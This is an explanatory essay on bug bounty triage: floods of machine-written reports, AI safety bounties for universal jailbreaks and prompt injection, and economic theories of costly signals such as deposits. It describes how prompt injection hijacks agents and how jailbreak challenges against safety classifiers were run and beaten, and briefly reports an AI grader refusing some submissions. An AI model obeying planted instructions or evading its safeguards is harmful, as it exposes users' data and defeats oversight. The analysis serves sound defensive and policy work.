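# Submission costs and triage in AI safety bug bounties

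## How bug bounties work and why machine-written reports overload them

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a flaw that meets published rules. The first recognizable one dates from 1995, when Netscape invited researchers to look for vulnerabilities in a test version of its browser, according to *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, by the security company Sophos. Google's program paid $17 million in 2025, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

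AI companies also offer AI safety bounties, which pay for reports of dangerous behavior by an AI system, such as a jailbreak (a prompt or method that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked). Both software and AI safety bounties need people to review reports, and language models have greatly increased that work. A model can write a plausible report in seconds, but checking it still takes a skilled person's time. Programs have responded partly by raising the submission cost, meaning anything a reporter gives up or risks by submitting (money, effort, reputation or privacy), and partly by looking for ways to sort reports with less work. AI safety programs have published little about their queues, so most of the evidence comes from software bounties.

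### One report, from submission to payment

A bug bounty usually involves three parties. The reporter finds the flaw and writes it up. The program is the organization that offers the bounty, together with the staff who judge the reports. The platform is a company, such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Intigriti, that hosts bounties for many programs and usually offers to check their reports for a fee.

In a hypothetical case, a reporter notices that changing one number in a shop's web address brings up another customer's invoice. The bounty program's rules list which sites are covered (the scope), which findings never earn money, and how much the program pays at each severity level. The reporter writes down the steps, explains what an attacker could do with them, and attaches a proof of concept, which is a working demonstration of the flaw that someone else can run. Here, it might be a short script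 that fetches an invoice from a test account.

The report then goes through triage, a first review of whether it is in scope, true, new and serious. On programs that buy HackerOne's triage service, HackerOne's analysts do this first. They filter out the reports that need no action and pass the rest to the program, as one of them explains in HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*. If the reporter has left out a step, the analyst asks for it, and the report closes automatically after 30 days without an answer.

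After the platform validates a report, the program usually checks it again. *HackerOne Process*, a handbook page from the software company GitLab, tells staff to "trust but verify" the platform's validation. They try the attack in a test environment, decide whether the behavior is a flaw or an intended feature, score its severity and open a ticket for the engineers. Only then do they mark the report "triaged", HackerOne's term for a report that has passed review. Engineers fix the flaw, the reporter may confirm that the fix works, and the report is closed as resolved. HackerOne's *Report States* lists four other ways a report can close, each with its own effect on the reporter's public reputation score.

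| How the report closes | What the program has decided | Change in reputation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolved | The flaw was real and new, and engineers have fixed it | +7 |
| Duplicate | Someone had already reported the flaw, or the program knew of it | +2 to −5, depending on the original report |
| Informative | The information is accurate but calls for no action | 0 |
| Not applicable | The report shows no reproducible flaw and no security impact | −5 |
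| Spam | The report describes no legitimate vulnerability, or is incoherent, abusive or an advertisement | −10 |

Under HackerOne's *Post Submission Guide*, a finding must be in scope, reproducible and previously unknown to earn money, and payment typically follows the fix. A duplicate can therefore describe a serious flaw accurately and earn nothing. A report marked informative is true by definition. So if a program has a validity rate of 25%, meaning it confirms 25% of submitted reports as real findings, the other 75% were not necessarily false.

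### The cost imbalance

Suppose that prompting a model for a report takes 10 seconds, and that an engineer needs 20 minutes to confirm that the flaw it describes does not exist. The engineer spends 120 times as long as the sender. A thousand such reports would take the sender less than three hours and the program about 333 hours, which is more than eight working weeks for one person.

The number of real findings those weeks of triage produce depends on the validity rate. Suppose for simplicity that a true report takes the same 20 minutes to check as a false one. At a validity rate of 25%, the thousand reports contain 250 real findings, which works out to 80 minutes of triage per finding. At 5%, they contain 50, or 6 hours and 40 minutes per finding. If checking one report takes time *t* and the validity rate is *v*, each real finding takes an average of *t*/*v* to triage, so a fivefold drop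 in validity means five times as much work per finding, even though no single report has become harder to check. An engineer who spends a full 40-hour week on triage can check 120 reports, which yields 30 real findings in the first case and six in the second.

Both rates occur in practice. HackerOne's average is roughly a quarter, while ppkarwasz, a maintainer of the widely used logging library Log4j, estimated in *Addressing AI-slop in security* that perhaps one report in twenty described even a minor legitimate issue. The figure of 20 minutes per report is, if anything, low. In *Agents vs. agents*, the search-software company Elastic writes that a typical report to its own bounty takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes. At 5% validity, that comes to 10 to 20 hours per finding. The software company HeroDevs compares thirty seconds to generate a report with an hour to review it, which is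 the same ratio of 120 to one.

Bug bounty programs received bad reports before language models. Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions it has received since December 2017, about 19%. But the older bad reports were quick to reject. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Daniel Stenberg (2024), who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, described "luck seekers" who searched its source code for suspicious patterns, or ran a basic scanner, and sent him the output without further analysis. Careful prose also used to be a fair sign of careful work, as *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out, so triagers could rely on it. Language models have made false reports faster to write and slower to identify.

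Not every sender wants the bounty. When Bugcrowd investigated a surge in its own submissions, it found novices running AI agents and automated pipelines that filed near-identical reports in bulk. It also found accounts linked to security firms that appeared to be using its triagers' work as free training data, sending thin reports from several accounts and training their AI systems on the verdicts. Rejections are useful to such a firm too, so a smaller reward would hardly deter it.

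### What the platforms have counted

In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice reports that the platform received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, a record and 76% more than a year earlier. Roughly 25% were "valid, exploitable vulnerabilities", a share that had held steady as submissions grew. Applying that share to both years implies that valid submissions rose from about 6,700 a month to 11,700, while the rest rose from about 20,000 to 35,000. Rice does not say how duplicates are counted in the 25%.

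Tony Lee, who runs HackerOne's triage, reported in *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026) that submission volume in the third quarter of 2026 was 22% above the second quarter and 130% above the same quarter of 2025. Lee dates the increase to February 2026, when more advanced models and tools came out.

Bugcrowd's queues grew by more than 334% in three weeks, not counting legitimate reports from researchers working in the traditional way. Computing reports that the surge came in March 2026 and that most of the reports were false positives or low-quality AI output. The figure may overstate the growth in submissions, because a queue also lengthens when triage falls behind, though Computing describes it as a quadrupling of submissions.

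HackerOne and Bugcrowd both sell triage. More than 85% of HackerOne's programs use its managed service, according to the company's *Beyond the Noise*. HackerOne (2026) repeated the 76% and 25% figures in the press release that launched a new paid validation product. Immunefi, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, advertises a triage service that "filters the noise" in its sales page *Where 92% of Web3's Critical Bugs Are Reported*. A platform gains when customers believe that there are too many reports to handle alone and that enough of them are real to keep the bounty open, and HackerOne's two figures support both beliefs.

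Organizations that receive the reports confirm that submissions have grown, even if the exact percentages are uncertain. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, though its post also promotes the workflow software behind its triage. Stenberg, in *ignore the slop*, put the 2026 rate at curl, which does not sell triage services, at more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

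### Four kinds of machine-generated report

A machine-generated report is one written mostly by an AI system, whether its claim is true or false. These reports can be fabricated, true but trivial or out of scope, duplicate, or valid, and a filter that stops one kind may not work on another.

A fabricated report describes a flaw that does not exist. Ding and colleagues list common forms, including nonexistent programming interfaces, made-up entries from the public catalog of vulnerabilities, and attack paths that do not connect. They also cite work in which models reported vulnerabilities in harmless code. Fabricated reports can fool experts. In devansh's *On AI Slop vs OSS Security*, a HackerOne triage lead describes cases where a decade of experience did not help to tell a hallucination from a real finding. Sophos engineers spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce a vividly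 written attack before concluding that the sender had made it all up. Trying to run the attack exposes the fabrication, and a program can shift that work to the reporter by requiring a proof of concept.

A true but trivial report has a working proof of concept but is of no use to the program. GitHub's *Raising the bar* describes reports the code-hosting company has received, often well written and technically accurate, that a malicious repository can run code on the machine of a user who chose to download it. The underlying software is designed to behave this way. Elastic receives reports that outsiders can see its source code, which is unavoidable in an open-source product.

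Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* has the best numbers on this. On November 5, 2026, a code-scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 vulnerability reports. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs with no security consequence and three as not bugs. Following the advice in the last report would have created the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 reports identified real bugs, but only 11% identified vulnerabilities. This is partly because curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. To handle reports like these, a program needs clear published rules on scope and severity, and someone who knows the product well enough to apply them.

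A duplicate report may describe a real, reproducible and serious flaw that someone else has already reported. Lee attributes the rise in duplicates to several researchers running the same AI tools on the same public code and getting the same results. Reporters often cannot know that a flaw has already been reported, because programs keep unfixed flaws secret. Penalties for duplicates therefore punish unlucky reporters as well as careless ones. A better filter is to compare each report with earlier ones, which only the program or the platform can do. This can still fail when models repackage flaws that developers fixed years ago without announcing it, as Ding and colleagues describe, because there is no public record to match against.

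Bounties exist to pay for valid reports, including machine-generated ones. Axios reported in *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that the security company Aisle used its agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, a cryptographic library that much of the internet relies on. A rule against AI-written text would have excluded those reports.

### From false reports to true ones

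The mix of the four kinds changed during 2026. Ding and colleagues report that about 5% of the reports to curl were valid in mid-2025, and the project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported that by April volume had doubled again, nearly every report showed signs of AI use, and the confirmed share had recovered to 15 or 16%. With twice as many reports and three times the share confirmed, curl had about six times as many real vulnerabilities to handle. Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 in 2026, but by November it had confirmed 81. Maintainers of more than two dozen other open-source projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

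Better tools are the most likely cause of the improvement. Stenberg notes that demonstrating a flaw convincingly used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". Curl's own numbers are ambiguous evidence for this, because the end of payments may also have driven away people who were submitting reports in the hope of a lucky payout. The improvement is uneven. False reports have become less common at some well-known open-source projects, but elsewhere they keep arriving, along with more valid ones. HackerOne's validity rate held steady through March, although Lee wrote in November that the ratio of good reports to bad was improving. Elastic's ratio fell, and its analysts still spent most of their time on reports that they closed as informative or not applicable.

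Valid reports take more work because the team must do more than triage them. For each one, Stenberg lists verifying the claim, judging its importance, writing a fix, tracing when the flaw entered the code, drafting a public advisory and corresponding with the reporter and the rest of the team. Suppose this work adds four hours, an invented and probably low figure, to the 20 minutes for triage. A thousand reports then take 533 hours if 5% are valid and 1,333 hours if 25% are. The time per real finding falls from nearly 11 hours to a little over five, but the team's total work grows two and a half times. HackerOne's customers appear to be in this position. Rice reports that they fixed only about 19% more vulnerabilities than a year earlier, against the 76% rise in submissions, and that their backlogs reached a record. Screening out careless senders frees some hours for that backlog, but most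 of the 1,333 hours go to real flaws that somebody has to fix.

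## What AI safety bounties pay for and why their reports are hard to judge

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run AI safety bounties. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their largest safety rewards for a universal jailbreak, one method that gets a model past its safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions. Google's program is closer to a software bounty. None of the three pays for jailbreaks in general, so someone who gets a chatbot to be rude, or to explain something easy to find with a search engine, earns nothing.

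### The programs in late 2026

OpenAI runs a public program and a private one. It opened the public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, mostly for failures of AI agents, which are systems that browse the web, send messages and take other actions for a user (OpenAI, 2026). The main target is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent then leaks the user's data or does something harmful. The attack has to work at least 50% of the time. OpenAI also pays for outputs that expose its proprietary information and for ways to evade account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but a reporter who finds another direct path to user harm may earn a reward, case by case, if OpenAI can take a specific step to fix it.

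The private program covers biology. OpenAI made it permanent in July 2026 and doubled the reward to $50,000, and it may give smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion (OpenAI, 2026). An earlier round on GPT-5 offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all ten test questions from a fresh chat without setting off moderation, and $10,000 to a team that needed several prompts.

Anthropic has used its bounties mainly to test classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. In mid-2026, it also launched a HackerOne program for jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the program without naming a reward.

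Google created a separate reward program for AI in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The program pays for reports of AI systems taking harmful unauthorized actions or leaking a user's private data or confidential model parameters. It does not pay for hallucinations, or for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content. At an invite-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, researchers filed more than 70 reports on Google's AI products and earned over $400,000, or roughly $5,700 per report.

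The details of Google's rules and Anthropic's current biology bounty come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post that reviews all three companies' programs.

| Program | Who can take part | Reward | Test of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | The public | $250 minimum | Plausible, material harm; prompt injection must work at least half the time |
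| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Accepted applicants who sign a nondisclosure agreement | $50,000 | One jailbreak defeats a preset biosafety challenge |
| Anthropic biology bounty | Invited or accepted researchers who sign a nondisclosure agreement | Up to $35,000 | A new jailbreak gets detailed answers to preset biology questions |
| Anthropic cyber program for Fable 5 | Security researchers, through HackerOne | Not announced | Anthropic's review of the reported jailbreak |
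| Google AI program | Outside researchers | Up to $20,000 | Mostly security failures, such as a data leak or a harmful action |

### Anthropic's early rounds

Anthropic has published the most about the results of its bounties. It was already paying invited researchers for finding safety flaws in chatbot outputs when it announced its first classifier bounty in August 2024, so Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) was not quite right to report that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders for such findings. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that gets the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

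In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), outsiders attacked a prototype for the same top reward. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run, so the result is weak evidence about any system Anthropic could practically have released.

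Anthropic then opened a challenge to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, using an improved version of the system and eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats with it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but then four participants did, counting a team of two as one. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. It had promised $10,000 to the first participant to get through all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The other $25,000, which it had not promised, went to the two others who finished.

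The next round, in May 2025, was again by invitation. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers, then moved the participants to a new program focused on Claude Opus 4. The $35,000 biology bounty and the Fable 5 program are the current versions.

Universal jailbreaks have stayed rare. Anthropic reported that testers spent 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on a later generation of classifiers, finding one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. A public bounty on Fable 5, described in the model's documentation and reported by SC Media, drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked only for particular tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

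### Replaying a jailbreak that works some of the time

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next. By contrast, a website flaw that shows one customer another's invoice can normally be reproduced.

Suppose a jailbreak works one time in ten, and each run is independent. A reviewer who tries it three times will see only refusals 73% of the time (0.9³) and may conclude that the reporter made it up. The reviewer needs many runs to tell an unreliable jailbreak from a false report. The unreliable jailbreak may still be dangerous, because an attacker who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success.

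The model can also change between the report and the review. OpenAI dropped GPT-5.5 from its Bio Bounty after July 27, 2026, 18 days after announcing the new terms, and kept only GPT-5.6 in scope. Anthropic did not change its classifiers during the February 2025 challenge, to give participants a fixed target, but it noted that in ordinary use it could update them as soon as it spotted an attack. So when a reviewer cannot reproduce a jailbreak, the reporter may have invented it, the reviewer may have been unlucky, or the company may have changed the system since the report.

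Jailbreak fixes are also a matter of degree, so "resolved" means less for a jailbreak than for a software flaw. A software engineer can often correct the faulty line of code and confirm that the attack has stopped working. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. One researcher says that Anthropic marked a Claude jailbreak as resolved and that the same prompts later worked again, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news summary of the researcher's article.

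### Deciding whether the answer is harmful

A reviewer who has reproduced a jailbreak still has to decide whether it matters. All four winners of the February 2025 challenge got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic ruled that one had used a universal jailbreak. A second was borderline because the participant had to give the model parts of the answer to the last question and make substantial changes for some others. The other two did not meet the definition because, as HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* explains, they had used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic had written its criteria in advance, but $20,000 still depended on a judgment call.

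The model may also answer fluently but incorrectly. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks make a model less capable. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, fell from 74% to as low as 32%. A reviewer without training in the subject could easily mistake a useless answer for a dangerous one.

The US government and Anthropic judged the evidence in the Amazon report very differently. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. After the government learned of the report, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a sister model, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could reproduce the attack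 code, and it concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders with the report could check it because the comparison models included competitors' products. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a separate case that month, in which a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

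As CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued while Fable 5 was offline, jailbreaks are unavoidable and the thing to assess is how much risk a given one poses. Software teams have a common scale for this, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. AI companies have no agreed equivalent. Anthropic has published an early draft of one for cyber jailbreaks, with five levels from 0 to 4. Reviewers score four things:

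- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily others could get hold of it

The sum sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops at level 0.

This makes severity depend on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in the Log4j logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same jailbreak today rates 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. A reviewer therefore has to know what other widely available models and tools can do at the time of the report.

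If a bounty paid by severity, which Anthropic does not propose, a reporter could also earn more under the draft by letting a method leak. A method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 on the last item in the list, while one that is already public gets full marks.

### Evidence that few people may see

Someone reporting a software flaw can usually prove it with a test account and made-up data. To prove a biology jailbreak, a reporter has to submit a detailed answer to a dangerous question and a method that may still work on a public model. OpenAI and Anthropic both require nondisclosure agreements for their biology bounties. They have not published who reviews the reports, but a reviewer needs the company's trust to handle the material and enough knowledge of biology to grade it. A bounty platform's ordinary triage analysts are unlikely to have both.

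Using an AI system to grade submissions does not fully solve the problem. In the February 2025 challenge, Anthropic had Claude compare each answer with one from an internal model that had no safeguards, and decide whether the two shared enough detail to count as harmful. An outside platform would not normally have such a model. The grader also refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one of the eight questions. Anthropic later estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a corrected rerun. But a single grading can decide a prize, so the company regraded the submissions of the two participants who had stopped one question short.

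### A thousand versions of one jailbreak

Automated search can produce many valid reports of the same few weaknesses, a problem the validity rate does not measure. Suppose a script tries 100,000 rewordings of a jailbreak and 1% of them work, giving the reporter 1,000 true jailbreaks. At 20 minutes each, checking them takes 333 hours, as long as checking 1,000 fabricated reports. The validity rate is 100%, but if the prompts exploit only four distinct weaknesses, the program has spent more than 83 hours on each.

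Software bounties pay once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Anthropic's software bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, has this rule in its May 2026 terms. Engineers can apply it because they can trace each report to a piece of code, fix that code and see which other attacks stop working.

A jailbreak usually has no such piece of code. Two prompts may exploit the same gap in a classifier even if they look unrelated, or need separate fixes even if they differ by only a sentence. The company may not know which is true until it has retrained the classifier, and retraining it another way might have given a different answer. Software could group similar reports before a person reads them, but someone still has to decide what counts as similar.

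The rules of the biology bounties exclude most prompt variants. A rewording that gets one answer out of ten does not qualify for the universal prize, and in the GPT-5 round only the first universal jailbreak could win the $25,000. If a program paid for every working prompt, people could earn money by using a script to generate variants.

### Little public evidence of flooding

There is little public evidence that machine-generated reports have overwhelmed AI safety bounties as they have some software bug bounties. The companies' announcements don't mention this problem, but they also give few figures for reports received, so a program could be overloaded without outsiders knowing.

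The closest evidence is indirect. Anthropic's software bounty requires a working proof of concept and closes false or purely theoretical AI-written reports as "Not Applicable". Anthropic probably wrote that rule because it was receiving such reports, but those reports concern its code and infrastructure. In June 2026, the company also said it was setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak submissions around the clock. It said the team would help it respond quickly to severe jailbreaks, and did not mention the number of submissions.

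Narrow scope and vetting may explain much of the quiet. OpenAI's public program excludes prompts that make a chatbot say something it should not, which would be the easiest reports to mass-produce. Its biology program requires a name, an affiliation, relevant experience and a signature before anyone can submit, which makes it hard to file in bulk from throwaway accounts. Anthropic said in both 2024 and 2025 that its bounties were invite-only so that it could give participants timely feedback, which in effect limited entry to about as many people as its staff could answer.

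The design of the public challenge also reduced reviewers' work. Participants held more than 300,000 chats, but an automated grader showed them whether each answer passed, and reviewers only had to judge whether four finishers' jailbreaks were universal. Failed attempts took computing time but very little staff time. A program that takes written reports by email lacks this automated screening, and Anthropic's software rules send people with jailbreaks to an email address.

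### Complaints about scope and pay

The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that all three companies' programs are too narrow. It reports that OpenAI's safety program had rewarded only six vulnerabilities since July 2025, months before its public launch, and that the average payout over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepted or rejected, or why. The post gives three possible explanations, the first of which it calls most likely: the systems may be mostly robust, too few people may know about the program, or OpenAI may be defining valid reports narrowly to save money. The figures don't show which is right, because six rewards out of ten reports would mean something very different from six out of ten thousand. But a researcher deciding whether to spend a month on OpenAI's agents has only these figures to go on.

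The post quotes OpenAI as saying it excludes jailbreaks because they are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". The Fable 5 episode supports this, since Anthropic's fix required a new classifier and caused more false alarms. However, biology jailbreaks are just as hard to fix, and OpenAI pays $50,000 for those. The exclusion therefore makes more sense as a decision about which harms justify the effort.

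The post also objects to the 50% threshold because a terrorist group would need a jailbreak to work only once, but the threshold applies to prompt injection, and OpenAI handles biology jailbreaks separately. A better example is an injection that works 10% of the time on a web page that 1,000 agents visit. It would hijack about 100 of them and still fall well short of the threshold. According to the post, the program's rules also accept "partial or probabilistic exploits" with high impact if the reporter can show the result was not a fluke. A reporter with a 10% attack cannot easily tell which standard OpenAI will apply.

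The post recommends making the programs less opaque by publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons and reward amounts but without details that would help an attacker. It also recommends admitting more people to the private bounties, though it says some bar is necessary to keep out spam. It suggests letting newcomers without a track record show how they work in a test environment, under a nondisclosure agreement, where a language model could grade their attempts.

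## When a cost separates good reports from bad ones: the theory of costly signals

A few years ago, people who sent false security reports had usually worked on them and believed them. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, recalls that such reports did little harm. Working out a possible attack took far more effort than checking one, and answering follow-up questions took the sender even more time, so people rarely bothered with a report that had a 1% chance of being right. With a language model, producing such a report takes almost no effort. Cohen proposes requiring a deposit of about $100 per report.

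Since the 1970s, economists have studied when a cost like this sorts people rather than just burdening them. It sorts them if those with something good to offer can bear it more easily than others, or gain more by bearing it.

### Spence's job market

The standard model comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be productive. But the employer can see the applicant's education, which takes money and effort to get.

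Spence's example has two groups of workers. Each worker in the first group produces 1 unit of value for the employer, and each worker in the second produces 2. Education doesn't change how much they produce. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer sets a minimum level of education, pays 2 to anyone who reaches it, and pays 1 to everyone else.

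Suppose the bar is 1.5 units. A less productive worker who reaches it earns 2, spends 1.5 and keeps 0.5, which is less than the 1 he would earn with no education. A more productive worker spends only 0.75 and keeps 1.25, which is more than 1. So only the more productive workers study, which confirms the employer's belief that educated applicants are productive. Any bar between 1 and 2 has this effect. Both groups study if the bar is lower and neither does if it is higher, so in those cases the employer cannot tell them apart.

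Within that range, raising the bar is pure waste. Moving it from 1.1 to 1.9 costs each productive worker another 0.4 and gives the employer no new information. Similarly, once a bounty program's report form deters careless reporters, adding more required sections makes good reporters do more work without helping the program identify them.

The example works because education costs the productive workers less. Economists call the general requirement the single-crossing condition. At every level of the signal, a little more of it must cost the better type less, relative to what that type stands to gain. The name comes from a graph in which each curve joins the combinations of education and pay that a given type of worker finds equally attractive. If the condition holds, a curve for one type crosses a curve for the other only once.

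Written vulnerability reports used to nearly meet the condition. Someone who had found a real flaw already had the steps, the error messages and the affected version, and could write them up in an hour or so. Someone without a flaw had to invent technical details and keep them consistent through a triager's questions. With language models, both tasks take almost no effort. Similarly, if education became free in Spence's example, both groups could meet any education requirement, and the employer would learn nothing from a degree.

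### Peacocks and burned money

Biologists have a similar idea, the handicap principle, which Amotz Zahavi proposed in the 1970s. In the version described in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, a peahen can take a peacock's train as a sign of a healthy male because the train takes a lot of resources to grow. The principle was controversial until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that appeared to vindicate it.

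In Grafen's model, though, signals are honest because a bigger display harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. *The Handicap Principle*, a critical review, argues that this logic differs from Zahavi's and that biologists have confused the two for decades. The distinction matters for a bounty program because a tedious submission form is a handicap, but it is no harder for a careless sender with a language model than for a careful one.

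A cost that is the same for everyone can still reveal something if people differ in what they expect to gain. Austen-Smith and Banks (2000), in *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, studied a sender who can talk for free and also destroy money in public. If a reporter has to burn $100 to be heard, one with a 50% chance at a $500 bounty will do it because they expect to gain $250, while one with a 5% chance expects to gain only $25 and won't.

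In *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik (2005) found an error in the main theorem of an earlier paper but showed that an important conclusion still holds, namely that burned money can lead senders to reveal everything they know. Kartik also proved that when senders can burn only a very small amount, the outcome is close to that of free talk. By the same reasoning, a program would learn very little from charging a token fee on a large bounty.

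### What happened when job applications became free to write

Nobody has measured how much information bounty programs lost when writing a report stopped taking effort. The closest measured parallel is in hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers submit a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. They split the sample at ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022.

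They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each one responded to the particular job, and marked down text that a worker had pasted from an earlier application. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, this averaged only about a minute and a half, but applications that took longer tended to score higher, even among those by the same worker. Hired workers whose proposals scored higher were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

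Before ChatGPT, employers favored workers whose proposals scored higher. On jobs that paid between $30 and $250, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. In the last months of the data, the figure was about $15, and scores no longer predicted five-star work.

The proposals' scores varied more than before, and those written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9, against 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among workers who used that tool, those who spent longer on a proposal tended to get lower scores. Effort still predicted who would do the job well, but employers could no longer see it in the writing. They also had more applications to read, an average of 63 per job, up from 29.

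To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market and removed written proposals from it. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures probably overstate what has happened so far, because the model assumes that writing carries no information. An employer in this market also picks one applicant and may never find out that another was better, whereas a bounty program that checks every report will still find the real flaws but will lose hours to triaging bad ones. The parallel is closer for a program that is too far behind to read everything and starts with the reports that look most careful.

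### When the program sets the price

*Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1990) distinguishes signaling from screening by who moves first. Writing a careful report is signaling because the reporter, who knows how much work went into the finding, acts first. Requiring a deposit is screening because the program, which knows less, sets the terms, and reporters then decide whether to accept them.

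A bounty program can also screen reporters by offering them a choice of terms. Joseph Stiglitz shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics with Spence and George Akerlof, in part for showing how a menu of contracts can reveal what the other side knows (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001). A program could offer $500 with no deposit, or $1,000 with a $200 deposit that it keeps if it rejects the report. A reporter with probability *p* of being paid expects 500*p* dollars from the first option and 1,000*p* − 200(1 − *p*) from the second, so the second is better when *p* is above about 29%. The program could then see from reporters' choices which of them were confident, and read their reports first.

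### Two attempts to price email

Email had the same problem decades earlier, since a spam message cost almost nothing to send but took some of the recipient's attention to read. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that the sender's computer solve a puzzle for every message, with a solution the recipient's computer could check quickly. A few seconds of computing per message would hardly trouble an ordinary user but would slow down anyone sending millions.

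Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be if spammers used a million hijacked computers to solve it. Holding spam to 1% of email would take 346 seconds of computing per message. The average machine sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, so it would spend almost six hours a day on puzzles. Data from a large British internet provider showed that many legitimate senders could not have kept up. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable. Spammers with hijacked computers could solve the puzzles more easily than honest users could, which is the reverse of what Spence's condition requires.

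*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes an "attention bond", a sum set by the recipient that an unrecognized sender must stake. After reading the message, the recipient keeps the money or returns it. The sender's expected cost is the size of the bond times the chance of losing it. If a recipient keeps 5% of the bonds from old friends and 90% of those from advertisers, a $1 bond costs a friend 5 cents on average and an advertiser 90 cents. A refundable deposit on a bounty report works the same way.

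Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, objected that hijacked computers could defeat attention bonds as well. Bonds would be easier to run in a bounty program than in an email system, because a bounty program handles far fewer messages and already needs a way to exchange money with reporters. Charging has a little experimental support. Loder and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Kraut and colleagues in which paid email stamps made senders more selective and reduced the number of messages, but recipients did not treat a stamp as a sign that a message was worth reading.

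### The break-even probability

Cohen supposes that even people who send mostly bogus reports must be right some of the time, or they would stop. The key quantity is the lowest chance of payment at which a report is still worth sending.

Let B be the bounty, c the reporter's cost of preparing and sending the report, D the deposit, and k the probability that an unpaid report forfeits the deposit. If the chance of payment is p, the reporter's expected profit is:

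pB − c − (1 − p)kD

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = (c + kD) / (B + kD)

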